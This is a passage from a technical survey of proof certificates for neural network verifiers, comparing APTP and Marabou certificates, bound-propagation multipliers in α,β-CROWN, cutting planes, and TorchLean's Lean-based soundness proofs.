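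NeuralSAT's advantage disappears once checking is included. Its certificates, in the format introduced by *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, leave out the Farkas vectors, so the checker must solve the leaves again. On the shared queries, checking took 731 seconds on average, which brought NeuralSAT's average total to 779 seconds, compared with 340 for PICID. An accepted certificate backed 58 of NeuralSAT's 135 UNSAT answers, compared with 94 of PICID's 95. Of NeuralSAT's other 77 answers, 22 had certificates that exceeded the time or memory limit for checking, and 55 had no certificate.

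## APTP: a shared certificate format that leaves the arithmetic to the checker

A Marabou certificate has to justify closing every leaf, so Marabou can certify its answers only when it uses methods whose reasoning it can record. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) avoids this restriction with a format called activation pattern tree proofs (APTP), which omits the justification and records only the case splits that lead to each leaf. The checker, APTPchecker, relies on Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, to prove that no leaf contains a violation.

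### What the certificate contains

An activation pattern specifies whether each neuron is active or inactive. A network with n neurons has up to 2^n patterns, as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) notes. A leaf fixes only some of the neurons, so it covers many patterns. In a network with four neurons, a leaf below a single split fixes one neuron and covers 8 of the 16 patterns.

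APTP writes each leaf as one line. The running example needs a split on the second neuron, which gives two lines:

```
(and (< N_2 0))
(and (>= N_2 0))
```

N_2 stands for b2, the second neuron's input. The rest of the file declares the variables and states the query, which here is the bounds on x1 and x2 and the condition that y is at least 0.25. The file contains no weights, because the checker reads them from the network's ONNX file. The Marabou certificate for this example records the same split but also needs seven multipliers.

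Verifiers that split on neurons need little change to produce this format. Whenever the verifier closes a case, it adds that case's splits to the certificate. It can close the case by any method, including bound propagation on a graphics processor, because the certificate does not record the method. Duong and colleagues first added APTP output to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and had added it to Marabou by the time of the conference. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer also develop NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2024 verification competition.

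The APTP paper reports the number of leaves in its certificates but not their size in bytes, so the size has to be estimated. A split such as `(>= N_1234 0)` takes about 14 bytes. A balanced tree with 230 leaves, the average for α,β-CROWN in the paper's tests, is about eight splits deep, so its leaves take up roughly 28 KB. On the largest network tested, with 3,072 neurons, Marabou's format would need about 6,100 multipliers per leaf. At 8 bytes each, the multipliers for the same tree would take up 11 MB, not counting lemmas.

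APTP certificates can be short even in the worst case. The limit on certificate length from the first section applies only if the checker runs in polynomial time, and APTPchecker isn't guaranteed to. If a property holds, neither half of any case split contains a violation, so a certificate with one split on any neuron is valid for every true UNSAT answer. Checking APTP certificates is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as verifying the network from scratch. The work a certificate saves depends on how much easier its leaves are to check than the original query.

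### How the checker works

APTPchecker takes the network file, the property and the certificate, and does the following:

1. It confirms that the leaves form a complete tree, with an active and an inactive case at every split.
2. It builds a mixed-integer linear program whose solutions are the inputs that violate the property.
3. For each leaf, it adds that leaf's case splits to the program and has Gurobi look for a solution.
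4. It returns "uncertified" if any leaf has a solution and "certified" if none has.

In the running example, Gurobi has to find the contradiction in each of the two leaves, whereas Marabou's checker only confirms each one by adding up equations.

Marabou's certificates start from a preprocessed query, but APTPchecker builds the program from the original network file. Starting from the original network removes the verifier's preprocessing and encoding from the trusted base, but adds the checker's own code for reading the network.

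Rejections can also be more informative. If Gurobi finds a solution at a leaf, the solution includes an input that the user can run through the network to see whether it really violates the property, whereas a faulty Farkas vector gives the user no input to test.

### The encoding of ReLU and its bounds

Let b be a neuron's input, f its output, and l and u the lower and upper bounds on b, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and these constraints:

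- f ≥ b and f ≥ 0
- f ≤ u·a
- f ≤ b − l·(1 − a)

If a is 0, the constraints force f to be 0 and b to be at most 0, so the neuron is inactive. If a is 1, they force f to equal b and b to be at least 0, so the neuron is active. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would allow exactly the triangle from the linear relaxation described earlier. A mixed-integer solver typically starts from this relaxation and then splits on variables such as a, so it runs its own branch and bound.

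The encoding matches the network exactly only if l and u are correct. APTP certificates contain no bounds, so a faulty verifier cannot pass wrong ones to the checker. APTPchecker computes its own bounds layer by layer, estimating each neuron's range. If the estimate does not determine a neuron's state, the checker tries to do so by optimizing the neuron's lower or upper bound.

An error in this step could make the checker accept a false answer. Suppose the second neuron in the running example had a bias of 5, so that b2 = 5 − 2·f1. Then b2 would range from −3 to 3, y could reach 3, and the correct answer to the query would be SAT. If the bound code wrongly gave b2 an upper bound of 0.2, the encoding would limit f2 to 0.2. Neither leaf would have a solution with y ≥ 0.25, so the checker would return "certified". The average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA was of this type. APTPchecker's bounds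 come with no certificate, so users have to trust the code that computes them.

### Making the checker faster

The checker also uses the bounds for stabilization, the most effective of its three optimizations. If the bounds show that a neuron is always active or always inactive within the input range, the checker replaces that neuron's constraints with a linear equation and drops the variable a. In the running example, both neurons are stable, so the program has no solution even before the checker adds the case splits.

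Pruning lets the checker skip some leaves. After showing that a leaf has no solution, the checker tries the leaf's parent, which has one split fewer. If the parent has no solution either, the checker can skip everything below it and move up again. It can also check several leaves in parallel on different processor cores, because no leaf's result depends on another's.

Pruning alone increased the number of problems solved by 5%, stabilization alone by 36%, and the two together by 46%. Pruning works only when the checker can prove a case that the verifier had to divide further, so its 5% gain shows that Gurobi sometimes proves more than the certificate requires.

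### Tests on 400 problems

Duong and colleagues used eight fully connected networks with 64 to 3,072 neurons and eight convolutional networks with 320 to 3,920. The largest has 1.7 million weights and biases. For each network, they sampled robustness properties at random until they had 25 with the answer UNSAT, or 400 in total. They left out ACAS Xu because verifiers could solve it without splitting on neurons, and residual networks because the checker does not support them.

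NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, each in two configurations, solved between 337 and 400 of the problems. APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the resulting certificates, with a combined limit of 1,000 seconds for verification, certificate writing and checking. The evaluation does not separately report the time spent writing certificates, which is probably small because the verifier only records splits that it makes anyway.

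The table describes the certificates from each verifier's best configuration. A neuron is undecided if neither the case splits nor the checker's bounds have fixed its state.

| Verifier | Leaves per certificate, mean | Median | Undecided neurons per leaf, mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

NeuralSAT's certificates have fewer leaves, but the checker has to do more work on each one. Some certificates with small trees went unchecked because Gurobi could not solve their leaves in time. Duong and colleagues suggest using the fastest verifier settings during development and then, once all the properties hold, switching to settings that produce easier leaves.

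In the submitted version of the paper, NeuralSAT with APTPchecker solved and certified 363 of the 400 problems, while Marabou with its own checker solved and certified 70. Marabou certified only one of the 200 problems on convolutional networks. These totals mostly reflect differences between the verifiers, because a checker cannot certify results for problems the verifier did not solve.

The conference presentation of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* includes a fairer comparison. Duong and colleagues took 54 problems Marabou had solved, extracted APTP certificates from Marabou's proofs, and timed both checkers on the same problems.

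| Checker | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 s | 204 s | 785 s |
| APTPchecker | 3 s | 9 s | 38 s |

The slides label the mean and median columns the other way around. This must be an error, because the mean could not be 4 seconds if half the checks took 204 seconds or more.

Surprisingly, solving the leaves again took less time than checking ready-made contradictions. Marabou's checker goes through every leaf and every lemma, and most lemmas in its original certificates are unnecessary. APTPchecker can skip parts of the tree and use many cores, and the test machine had 64. The presentation does not separate these effects, so the result does not show that certificates without Farkas vectors are inherently faster to check.

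On ACAS Xu, the comparison in the previous section had the opposite result, and NeuralSAT's certificates took far longer to check than PICID's. APTP checking times seem to depend heavily on how hard the leaves are for the solver, which is difficult to predict from the certificate's size.

### What "proven correct" covers

The abstract of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* calls the checking algorithm "proven correct". The proof in the submitted version is a short argument on paper. The argument is that the leaves together cover all the activation patterns and each leaf is a simple linear program that represents the network exactly, so the checker certifies a result only if no violation exists. The proof assumes that the solver is correct.

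A leaf would be a simple linear program if the case splits fixed every neuron, but the table above shows hundreds of undecided neurons per leaf. The conclusion still follows, because the 0-or-1 variables represent undecided neurons exactly as long as the bounds are right. But checking a leaf is no longer simple, because the solver has to rule out every combination of active and inactive neurons, and a leaf with 545 undecided neurons has up to 2^545 combinations.

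APTPchecker's reliance on Gurobi weakens the usual case for a separate checker, which is that it is much simpler than the verifier. APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, compared with some 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, but the hardest reasoning takes place inside Gurobi, a large closed-source program.

Duong and colleagues also examined the code with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program. They first cut the checker to about 100 lines by removing all optimizations, and replaced Gurobi with a stand-in that treats a leaf as proved if the numbers in it add up to zero or more. On each of the 58 paths that CrossHair explored, the program returned "certified" exactly when every leaf passed this test. CrossHair then reached its time limit and reported the overall result as "UNKNOWN".

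The experiment gives some assurance about the loop over the leaves, but it does not cover the ReLU encoding, the code that reads the network, the bounds or the pruning. It also cannot show what happens when Gurobi stops without an answer. The checker must not count such a leaf as proved.

Even so, an accepted APTP certificate is better evidence than the verifier's answer alone. A false answer passes only if the checker's bounds or Gurobi also miss the violation the verifier missed, and they use different code from the verifier and often a different method. The 400 problems do not test how well the checker catches false answers in practice, because the answer to all of them is UNSAT.

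### Trusting Gurobi

Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic, and Zombori and colleagues exploited such arithmetic to fool the verifier MIPVerify with a network containing very large weights. Gurobi was one of the solvers in their experiment. APTPchecker takes its ReLU encoding from the paper that introduced MIPVerify, so the same attack might work against it, although the checker's separate bound computation could change the outcome.

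Duong and colleagues reply that users could run several solvers to guard against errors in any one. This would help with a programming error that only one solver has, but less with rounding, because different solvers can fail on the same problem for the same reason. The attack by Zombori and colleagues, for example, succeeded with all three solvers they tried. Running more solvers also multiplies the checking time.

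Their other defence is that proof checkers usually rely on a few external tools, such as a theorem prover. The comparison is not very close, because a theorem prover such as Isabelle accepts a theorem only after a small core program has checked every step, and Gurobi has no such core. Errors in mature solvers also occur in practice. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers for logic problems, and four of them, including the widely used z3, wrongly reported UNSAT. None of the five is a mixed-integer solver, so the finding doesn't show how often Gurobi errs.

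### Would certificates from the solver close the gap?

If the solver produced an exact certificate for each leaf, users would no longer have to trust its answers. For a leaf in which every neuron has a fixed state, a Farkas vector of fractions would be enough. If some neurons are undecided, the solver makes further splits, so the certificate would have to include those splits and a contradiction at the end of each branch, much like a Marabou proof tree. It would also have to justify any extra constraints the solver derived.

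The bounds in the encoding would need certificates too. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a suitable form. If the constraints are A·v ≤ b, where v lists all the variables, then a certificate that a weighted sum g·v is at most β is a vector of nonnegative multipliers λ with λ·A = g and λ·b ≤ β. In the running example, adding x1 ≤ 3 and −x2 ≤ 1 with multipliers of 1 proves that x1 − x2, and therefore b1, is at most 4. A checker can confirm this in exact arithmetic without running a solver.

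Gokavarapu designs a complete verifier that combines these certificates with Farkas vectors, and outlines how to test it but gives no results. The computing resources it would need on networks of the size that Duong and colleagues used are therefore unknown.

Work on related problems suggests that certifying a solver's branch and bound is feasible. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many conditions in a logic formula as possible. Its proofs also account for preprocessing and other techniques that make the solvers fast. But MaxSAT variables are only true or false, whereas the leaves of an APTP tree also contain real numbers.

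General-purpose solvers that already produce proofs are probably too slow. In preliminary tests by Isac and colleagues, the SMT solver cvc5 failed to solve a single ACAS Xu query in two hours. It did solve the leaves that Marabou's checker had rejected in 2022, but those leaves came from much deeper trees than most APTP leaves do. A verifier could make the leaves easier by splitting further, but this would make the certificate larger.

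Certificate formats for propositional logic solvers also trade off short certificates against easy checking. In the DRAT format, a certificate lists each new condition but not the earlier ones it follows from, so the checker has to search for them. The LRAT format lists them too, and Philipp explains that this makes the checker small enough to verify formally. APTP is like DRAT in this respect, and Marabou's format is like LRAT.

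Tools can convert DRAT certificates to LRAT, and a similar conversion could work for neural networks. The verifier would write a short APTP certificate, and a program like APTPchecker would solve the leaves and add the missing splits and multipliers. A small exact checker, such as the one in Imandra, could then check the result. Users would not need to trust Gurobi or the converter, because the exact checker would reject any faulty step they introduced. Isac and colleagues also note that APTP proofs need further elaboration before they can be translated into a standard format. The converted certificate would lose APTP's size advantage, and users would still have to trust the verifier's preprocessing unless the exact checker read the original network directly.

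## Certificates for verifiers that propagate bounds

α,β-CROWN does not run Simplex as Marabou does. Its bound propagation on graphics processors makes each case of the search very cheap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, tested an early version on 100 robustness queries for a classifier of small colour photographs. It took an average of 118 seconds per query and went through 208,018 branches. An older verifier that solved linear programs took 2,368 seconds for 1,021 branches and ran out of time on 36% of the queries, compared with 3% for the new one.

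The description of α,β-CROWN in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues mentions no certificates. The APTP format can record α,β-CROWN's case splits but none of the reasoning that closes a case. A certificate could record that reasoning using numbers α,β-CROWN already computes, called alpha and beta. Any values of these numbers give a valid bound if each is within a simple range, so a checker would not need to trust the program that chose them.

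### From the output back to the input

Suppose a neuron's input b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, so that its state is uncertain. α,β-CROWN encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines:

α·b ≤ ReLU(b) ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle from the first section. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier can set its slope α to any value from 0 to 1. If b is positive, ReLU(b) equals b, and α·b is no larger because α is at most 1. If b is negative, ReLU(b) is 0, and α·b is not positive because α is at least 0. Every slope in this range therefore gives a valid lower line, whatever l and u are.

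The verifier uses these lines to find a lower bound on the network's output, working backwards:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each uncertain ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. Either replacement can only lower the sum. An active neuron becomes its own input, and an inactive one becomes 0.
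3. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier substitutes these sums, collects the terms and repeats step 2 for that layer.
4. At the input layer, it has a linear expression that never exceeds the network's output. To find the minimum over the box, it takes the lower end of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper end of each input with a negative one.

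Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that such a pass takes about as much computation as computing a gradient, the basic step in training a network. They also say it gives much tighter bounds than plain intervals because intervals treat the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently.

The upper lines require l and u for every uncertain neuron. The verifier can find these bounds by treating each such neuron as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it.

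### The absolute value as an example

Take y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, with the claim that y > −0.1. The sum equals |x|, so its true minimum is 0. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two neurons, the lower lines give

y ≥ α1·x + α2·(−x) = (α1 − α2)·x

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −|α1 − α2|. Equal slopes cancel and give y ≥ 0, which proves the claim. Slopes of 0.55 and 0.5 give y ≥ −0.05, which is also enough to prove it. Slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1, which is not enough.

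α,β-CROWN chooses the slopes by gradient ascent, a numerical search that adjusts them step by step to raise the bound. If the search stops early or has a bug, it may return poor slopes and a useless bound, but no slopes between 0 and 1 can give a false one. A checker only has to confirm that the slopes are in range and repeat the short calculation above. Rounding a slope is harmless for the same reason. If 0.5 becomes 0.50001, the bound moves by 0.00001 and remains valid.

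*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) treats |x| as a single activation function and allows any lower slope from −1 to 1. The difference α1 − α2 covers the same range.

### The multiplier for a case split

Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron in the example. On the branch x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) equals x. A slope of 0 for the second neuron then gives y ≥ x, whose minimum over the whole interval is −1. The bound is poor because step 4 still allows negative values of x.

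Here the verifier could just shrink the interval to [0, 1]. But a split on a hidden neuron often imposes a condition such as x1 ≥ x2, which cuts the input box diagonally and leaves a region that is not a box.

β-CROWN handles such conditions with a multiplier β that is zero or positive. On the branch x ≥ 0, it subtracts β·x from the lower bound. This can only lower the bound, because x is not negative there, so

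y ≥ x − β·x = (1 − β)·x

With β = 1, this gives y ≥ 0. On the branch x ≤ 0, the verifier adds β·x instead, which again can only lower the bound. ReLU(x) is 0 on that branch, so a slope of 0 for the second neuron and β = 0 give y ≥ 0. The two branches together prove the claim.

In a larger network, the verifier makes the same change during the backward pass. At each neuron it has split on, it subtracts β from the coefficient of the neuron's input in the active case and adds β in the inactive case. Wang and colleagues prove that every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the search does not find the best β.

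The multiplier also reveals cases that cannot occur. In the running example from the first section, b2 is never above −2, so the second neuron cannot be active. If the verifier assumes that it is active, the backward pass gives a lower bound of 2.25 + 2·β on the output 0.25 − y. This bound grows without limit as β grows, which indicates that the case is impossible. A certificate needs only one value of β that makes the bound positive, and β = 0 is enough here.

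### Alpha and beta as multipliers in a linear program

A neuron with input b and output f satisfies f − b ≥ 0 and f ≥ 0. Multiplying the first condition by α and the second by 1 − α, then adding them, gives the lower line, f − α·b ≥ 0. The slope α therefore determines the weight of each condition in the proof of the bound. β is the weight on the condition that a case split adds.

Such weights are the dual variables of a linear program, with one for each constraint. Any valid choice of them proves a bound on the optimum. Wang and colleagues give formulas for converting α and β into dual variables. They also prove that the best α and β reach exactly the optimum of the linear program with the same l and u for every neuron. α,β-CROWN can prove a tighter bound than this linear program because it also adjusts the slopes used to compute l and u.

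Marabou's certificates already contain the bounds f ≥ 0 and a = f − b ≥ 0, so a Farkas vector can combine these into any lower line. The upper line is not among the five ReLU rules that Isac and colleagues support. If a rule for it were added, a checker like Marabou's could in principle accept a leaf that α,β-CROWN closed, provided a converter first turned α and β into a Farkas vector. The bounds l and u in each upper line would need separate proofs.

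### What the certificate would contain

A certificate for a whole run would be a proof tree with these numbers at each leaf:

- one slope α for each uncertain neuron whose lower line the bound uses
- one multiplier β for each case split on the path to the leaf
- the slopes and multipliers that justify l and u for the uncertain neurons, unless the certificate stores them once for the whole tree

If the verifier splits the input box instead of a neuron, the leaf has a smaller box and needs no β for that split.

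The certificate's size depends mainly on how the verifier justifies l and u. Take a network with 3,072 hidden neurons in six layers of 512, all uncertain. The final bound at a leaf uses at most 3,072 slopes, or 12 KB at 4 bytes each. But every neuron's l and u come from backward passes that have their own slopes. If each of these bounds has a separate set, there are 7.9 million slopes, or 31 MB. Wang and colleagues share slopes among all the neurons in a layer, which reduces the number to about 15,000, or 61 KB.

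Bounds that the verifier computes before its first split hold in every case, so the certificate has to justify them only once. If the verifier tightens these bounds after a split, the certificate needs additional slopes for the leaves below that split.

At 12 KB per leaf, a tree with 208,018 leaves would take up 2.6 GB. On a deeper photograph classifier, β-CROWN averaged only 41 branches per query, and a tree with 41 leaves would need 0.5 MB. Marabou's format needs roughly twice as many numbers per leaf. A certificate could store each slope in a single byte, since all 256 values would be valid slopes, but the bounds would be slightly looser.

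### What the checker recomputes

The checker would read the network and the query and confirm that the splits cover every case. It would then recompute l and u from the stored slopes, confirm that every α is between 0 and 1 and every β is at least 0, and run the backward pass for each leaf. It would accept a leaf if the resulting bound is positive. In a fully connected network, the final pass takes about one multiplication per weight. Recomputing l and u takes thousands of passes if every neuron needs its own, so the checking time depends heavily on whether the leaves can share these bounds.

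The checker never uses the verifier's own bounds, so the average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA could not make the checker's result wrong unless its programmers made the same mistake.

Exact arithmetic is harder here than in Marabou's leaf test, where no term has more than three factors. A backward pass multiplies by another weight and another slope at every layer, so the numbers gain digits with depth. The upper lines make this worse because their slopes involve division. For l = −1 and u = 2, the slope is 2/3, which has no finite binary or decimal form, and adding hundreds of fractions with different denominators can produce a very large denominator.

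The certificate can avoid these fractions by supplying a rounded upper line. Because ReLU is convex, a line that is at or above its graph at both ends of the interval is also at or above it everywhere in between. For l = −1 and u = 2, the line 0.67·b + 0.67 is valid because it equals 0 at b = −1 and 2.01 at b = 2, where ReLU equals 0 and 2.

The checker can also drop digits from coefficients between layers. If it replaces a coefficient of 0.123456 with 0.1234 for a neuron whose value lies between −1 and 3, the product changes by at most 0.000168. Subtracting that amount from the bound keeps it valid.

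A faster option is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The checker can then use ordinary floating-point numbers, and the true value always stays between the computed bounds. These bounds are slightly looser than exact ones, so the checker may reject a leaf whose margin is very small.

Margins this small can also make the verifier's own answers wrong. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, but its soundness proofs assume real numbers. Each 32-bit operation can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10^−8, and a single bound can involve millions of operations. In one of the control examples by Li and colleagues, a stability condition passes if a certain value stays below 10^−6.

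### What exists so far

No published tool seems to write out α and β for a complete branch-and-bound run and have a separate program check them. Komendantskaya discusses α,β-CROWN's method alongside Marabou's and calls for certified checking to cover more verifiers. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a way to check bounds from external verifiers, including CROWN's, in the theorem prover Lean.

The theory is more developed. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) requires a list of multipliers for every step that tightens a bound, fixes a neuron's state or closes a case. It also requires an exact checker for these lists. In the complete verifier mentioned in the previous section, multipliers can also close a case by proving that the property holds throughout it, as α and β do.

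The design also has a rule for merging branches. If one branch has a certificate for y ≥ 0 and the other has one for y ≥ −0.05, then y ≥ −0.05 holds in both, and the verifier can reuse this bound elsewhere in the search.

### Certificates for a simplified network

Some verifiers simplify the network before they try to prove anything, a technique called abstraction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, by Elboher, Isac, Katz, Ladner and Wu, proposes a two-part certificate for this technique, introduced in the section on certificate size. One part is a proof about a simpler network with merged neurons, and the other proves that this network covers every output of the original.

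The verification tool CORA merges neurons and replaces them with intervals. The simpler network therefore has a range of possible outputs for each input, and the property must hold for all of them.

A fast verifier that produces no proofs can do most of the search for a suitable simplification. Once it returns UNSAT for a simplified network, the method generates both parts of the certificate. If either part fails, the method goes back to a less simplified network.

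Marabou produces the proof for the simpler network. Marabou does not normally accept an interval as a bias, so the paper offers two encodings. The first replaces the neuron's equation with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. The second adds an input to the network, limits it to the interval and connects it directly to the neuron.

The program that checks the coverage proof takes the original query and the simpler network as input. It processes the layers in order, confirms that the remaining weights match the original ones, and recomputes each interval from the bounds of the merged neurons. It does not need to determine which neurons to merge. The paper suggests writing this checker with exact arithmetic and proving it correct, since its reliability matters more than its speed.

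A checker has to confirm that the two parts use the same interval, because they don't in the paper's example. The merged neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but the query for Marabou uses an interval from −0.05 to 0.45, which the paper gives elsewhere as the range of the output. At the central input, the original network's output is 0.2, so the remaining neurons must contribute between 0.65 and 0.75. With the interval in the query, the simpler network could only produce outputs between 0.6 and 1.2 at that input, which excludes the true output of 0.2. This is probably a slip in writing, but the same mistake in a program could lead to a false UNSAT answer.

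The paper describes work in progress and gives no implementation or measurements. Its coverage rules do not extend to bound propagation with α and β. But the two parts are independent, so a certificate based on α and β could replace Marabou's proof tree for the simpler network.

### Cutting planes

α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra linear conditions that make the relaxation tighter. A cut can link neurons in different layers and can include the 0-or-1 variables that record whether neurons are active. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended bound propagation to use such conditions. They took the cuts from an off-the-shelf mixed-integer solver, with its own case splitting turned off. The resulting verifier was the first to solve every query in the benchmark oval20, in under 5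 seconds each on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many queries as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

A cut enters the backward pass with a multiplier, much like a case split. Zhang and colleagues prove that every nonnegative multiplier gives a valid lower bound for the relaxation with the cuts added. This result does not show that the cuts themselves are true. In the absolute-value example, adding the false cut y ≥ 0.5 with a multiplier of 1 would give a lower bound of 0.5 on y, although y is 0 at x = 0. A certificate must therefore include a justification for each cut it uses.

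Some of these justifications would be short. For example, if 2·z1 + 2·z2 ≤ 3 and both variables must be 0 or 1, then z1 + z2 is a whole number no greater than 1.5, so it is at most 1. Solvers derive many cuts by rounding in this way. A checker could repeat the step exactly if the certificate listed the conditions and multipliers used. The verifier uses only the finished cut, so the solver would have to supply the derivation as well.

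*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, a method now part of α,β-CROWN that derives cuts from the verifier's own search. If the verifier has shown that no violation exists when neurons 3 and 8 are both active, it can add the cut z3 + z8 ≤ 1. This cut excludes some of the network's real behaviour, but no violations. These cuts look easier to certify than a solver's, because the certificate for the case already ruled out would also justify the cut, just as PICID's certificates justify its clauses. The full certificate would have to list the cuts in order, so that no cut depended on itself.

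Bounds that involve several neurons need a similar justification. Shmuel and Katz added such bounds to Marabou for a small, selected group of neurons. Marabou then solved 49% more queries and took 17% less time, so leaving these bounds out to keep certificates simple would lose those gains.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the query to a mixed-integer solver. The values of α and β cannot certify the solver's answers, because the solver does its own branch and bound.

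### Zonotopes and curved activation functions

The coverage rules for merged neurons use boxes, with a separate interval for each neuron. A zonotope is a more precise shape. It describes each neuron's value by a linear formula in shared parameters that range from −1 to 1, so it keeps track of how neurons vary together. For an uncertain ReLU, it can use two parallel lines with any slope λ from 0 to 1:

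λ·b ≤ ReLU(b) ≤ λ·b + max(−λ·l, (1 − λ)·u)

In the absolute-value example, a slope of 1/2 for both neurons gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, which is the exact range, while separate intervals give 0 ≤ y ≤ 2. A checker could treat λ like α and accept any value in its allowed range. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* mentions shapes more precise than boxes but has no proof rules for them.

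Curved activation functions are a larger gap in certificate coverage. α,β-CROWN supports the sigmoid, tanh, softmax and sine, which Marabou's certificates do not cover. No published certificate format appears to cover the sigmoid or softmax.

The bounds for these functions also have parameters that a checker need not trust. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), curves upwards for negative x, so every tangent there lies on or below the graph for all x ≤ 0. The verifier can choose any point of contact, just as it can choose any α. For positive x the sigmoid curves downwards, so tangents give upper bounds. If the interval includes both negative and positive x, the checker can split it at zero and test a proposed line on each side.

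The main difficulty is arithmetic. The sigmoid's tangent at x = 0 is 0.5 + 0.25·x, which a checker can store exactly. The tangent at x = −1 has coefficients that involve e and are irrational, so the checker can't store them exactly as fractions. It would have to compute upper and lower bounds on the exponential and move the line down far enough to cover the error. This would require a proved error bound for the exponential, which a ReLU checker doesn't need.

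Softmax turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A checker could handle the division in exact arithmetic and would need rounding only for the exponential. For positive s and t, 1/s ≥ 2/t − s/t², so the verifier can choose any positive t. For a product x·y with lower bounds p on x and q on y, (x − p)·(y − q) cannot be negative, which gives x·y ≥ q·x + p·y − p·q. Li and colleagues use this bound and three similar ones for products. Any weighted average of two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound.

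Case splits on curved activation functions add little difficulty. The verifier can split a neuron's input at any value, and the Imandra checker already accepts such splits.

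## TorchLean: network, verifier and checker in one theorem prover

The soundness proof in Imandra covers the equations in a certificate file but not the step from the network to those equations. TorchLean addresses that step by defining the network in the theorem prover Lean. Robert Joseph George and colleagues at Caltech, Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Illinois developed TorchLean. One of them, Huan Zhang, also co-wrote *Beta-CROWN*.

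A network usually starts as a PyTorch program, becomes an ONNX file, and is then converted to the verifier's internal format. *TorchLean* points out that each conversion can change the function the network computes. For example, if two programs handle image padding differently, a valid certificate can describe the wrong network. In TorchLean, the user writes the network in Lean, in a style close to PyTorch's, and Lean turns this definition into a graph. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, bound its outputs and prove theorems about it.

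### The graph and its meaning

The graph is a numbered list of nodes. Each node records an operation, the numbers of the nodes that supply its inputs, and the shape of its result. The weights are in a separate store. The running example needs five nodes:

1. Input: (x1, x2)
2. Linear: b1 = x1 − x2
3. ReLU: f1 = ReLU(b1)
4. Linear: b2 = −2·f1
5. ReLU: y = ReLU(b2)

A node can take inputs only from lower-numbered nodes, so the graph has no loops and the nodes can always be evaluated in order. The graph's formal meaning is the function this evaluation computes. The definition does not fix the type of number. Proofs use real numbers, normal runs use floating-point numbers, and bound propagation uses intervals.

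Shapes are part of Lean's types, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together before it runs. The Imandra proof needed extra conditions to rule out lists of the wrong length.

TorchLean also proves that the translation from program to graph is correct, but only for a limited class of programs without loops or branches. For every input, the graph returns the same value or the same error as the program.

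### Why the interval bounds are sound

For a linear node, TorchLean uses the lower or upper end of each input's interval, depending on the sign of that input's weight. For a ReLU node, it applies ReLU to both ends of the input's interval. On the running example, this is the same calculation we did by hand in the first section. It gives [0, 0] for node 5, so the answer is UNSAT.

The soundness proof first shows, for each operation, that if a node's inputs lie within their intervals, its result lies within the interval that the rule produces. It then shows by induction over the node numbers that this holds for every node's result. The induction covers the nodes that supply a node's inputs before the node itself, so the proof for that node's operation applies.

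The resulting theorem applies to any list of intervals that agrees with the rule at every node, whether Lean or an outside program computed them. If the input lies in its box, every value in the network lies in its interval. A second theorem connects this result to the program that computes the intervals in Lean. Both theorems assume that evaluation and bound propagation succeed, because a missing weight or a wrong dimension produces an error instead of a value.

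The *Verification* chapter of TorchLean's guide lists the operations that the interval proof covered as of May 2026, including addition, subtraction, elementwise multiplication, linear layers, ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid, sine and cosine. TorchLean is therefore an exception to the lack of sigmoid certificates described in the previous section, but only for intervals and only in exact arithmetic.

The theorem does not cover convolution, pooling or softmax. Lean can compute bounds for some operations the theorem does not cover, but the theorem does not guarantee that those bounds are sound. An incorrect rule cannot be proved sound, so attempting a proof for average pooling would have exposed the error in auto_LiRPA.

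### Linear bounds and the meaning of β

TorchLean also computes CROWN-style linear bounds, which track how values depend on the input. The guide names a soundness theorem for checking CROWN certificates and two more for the steps that use α and β. TorchLean's *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)* describes the same method as for intervals, which is to prove each operation sound and then use induction over the graph. Some operations have no proved linear rule. For some of these, TorchLean uses the interval bounds instead, so the result is looser but still sound if the interval bounds are.

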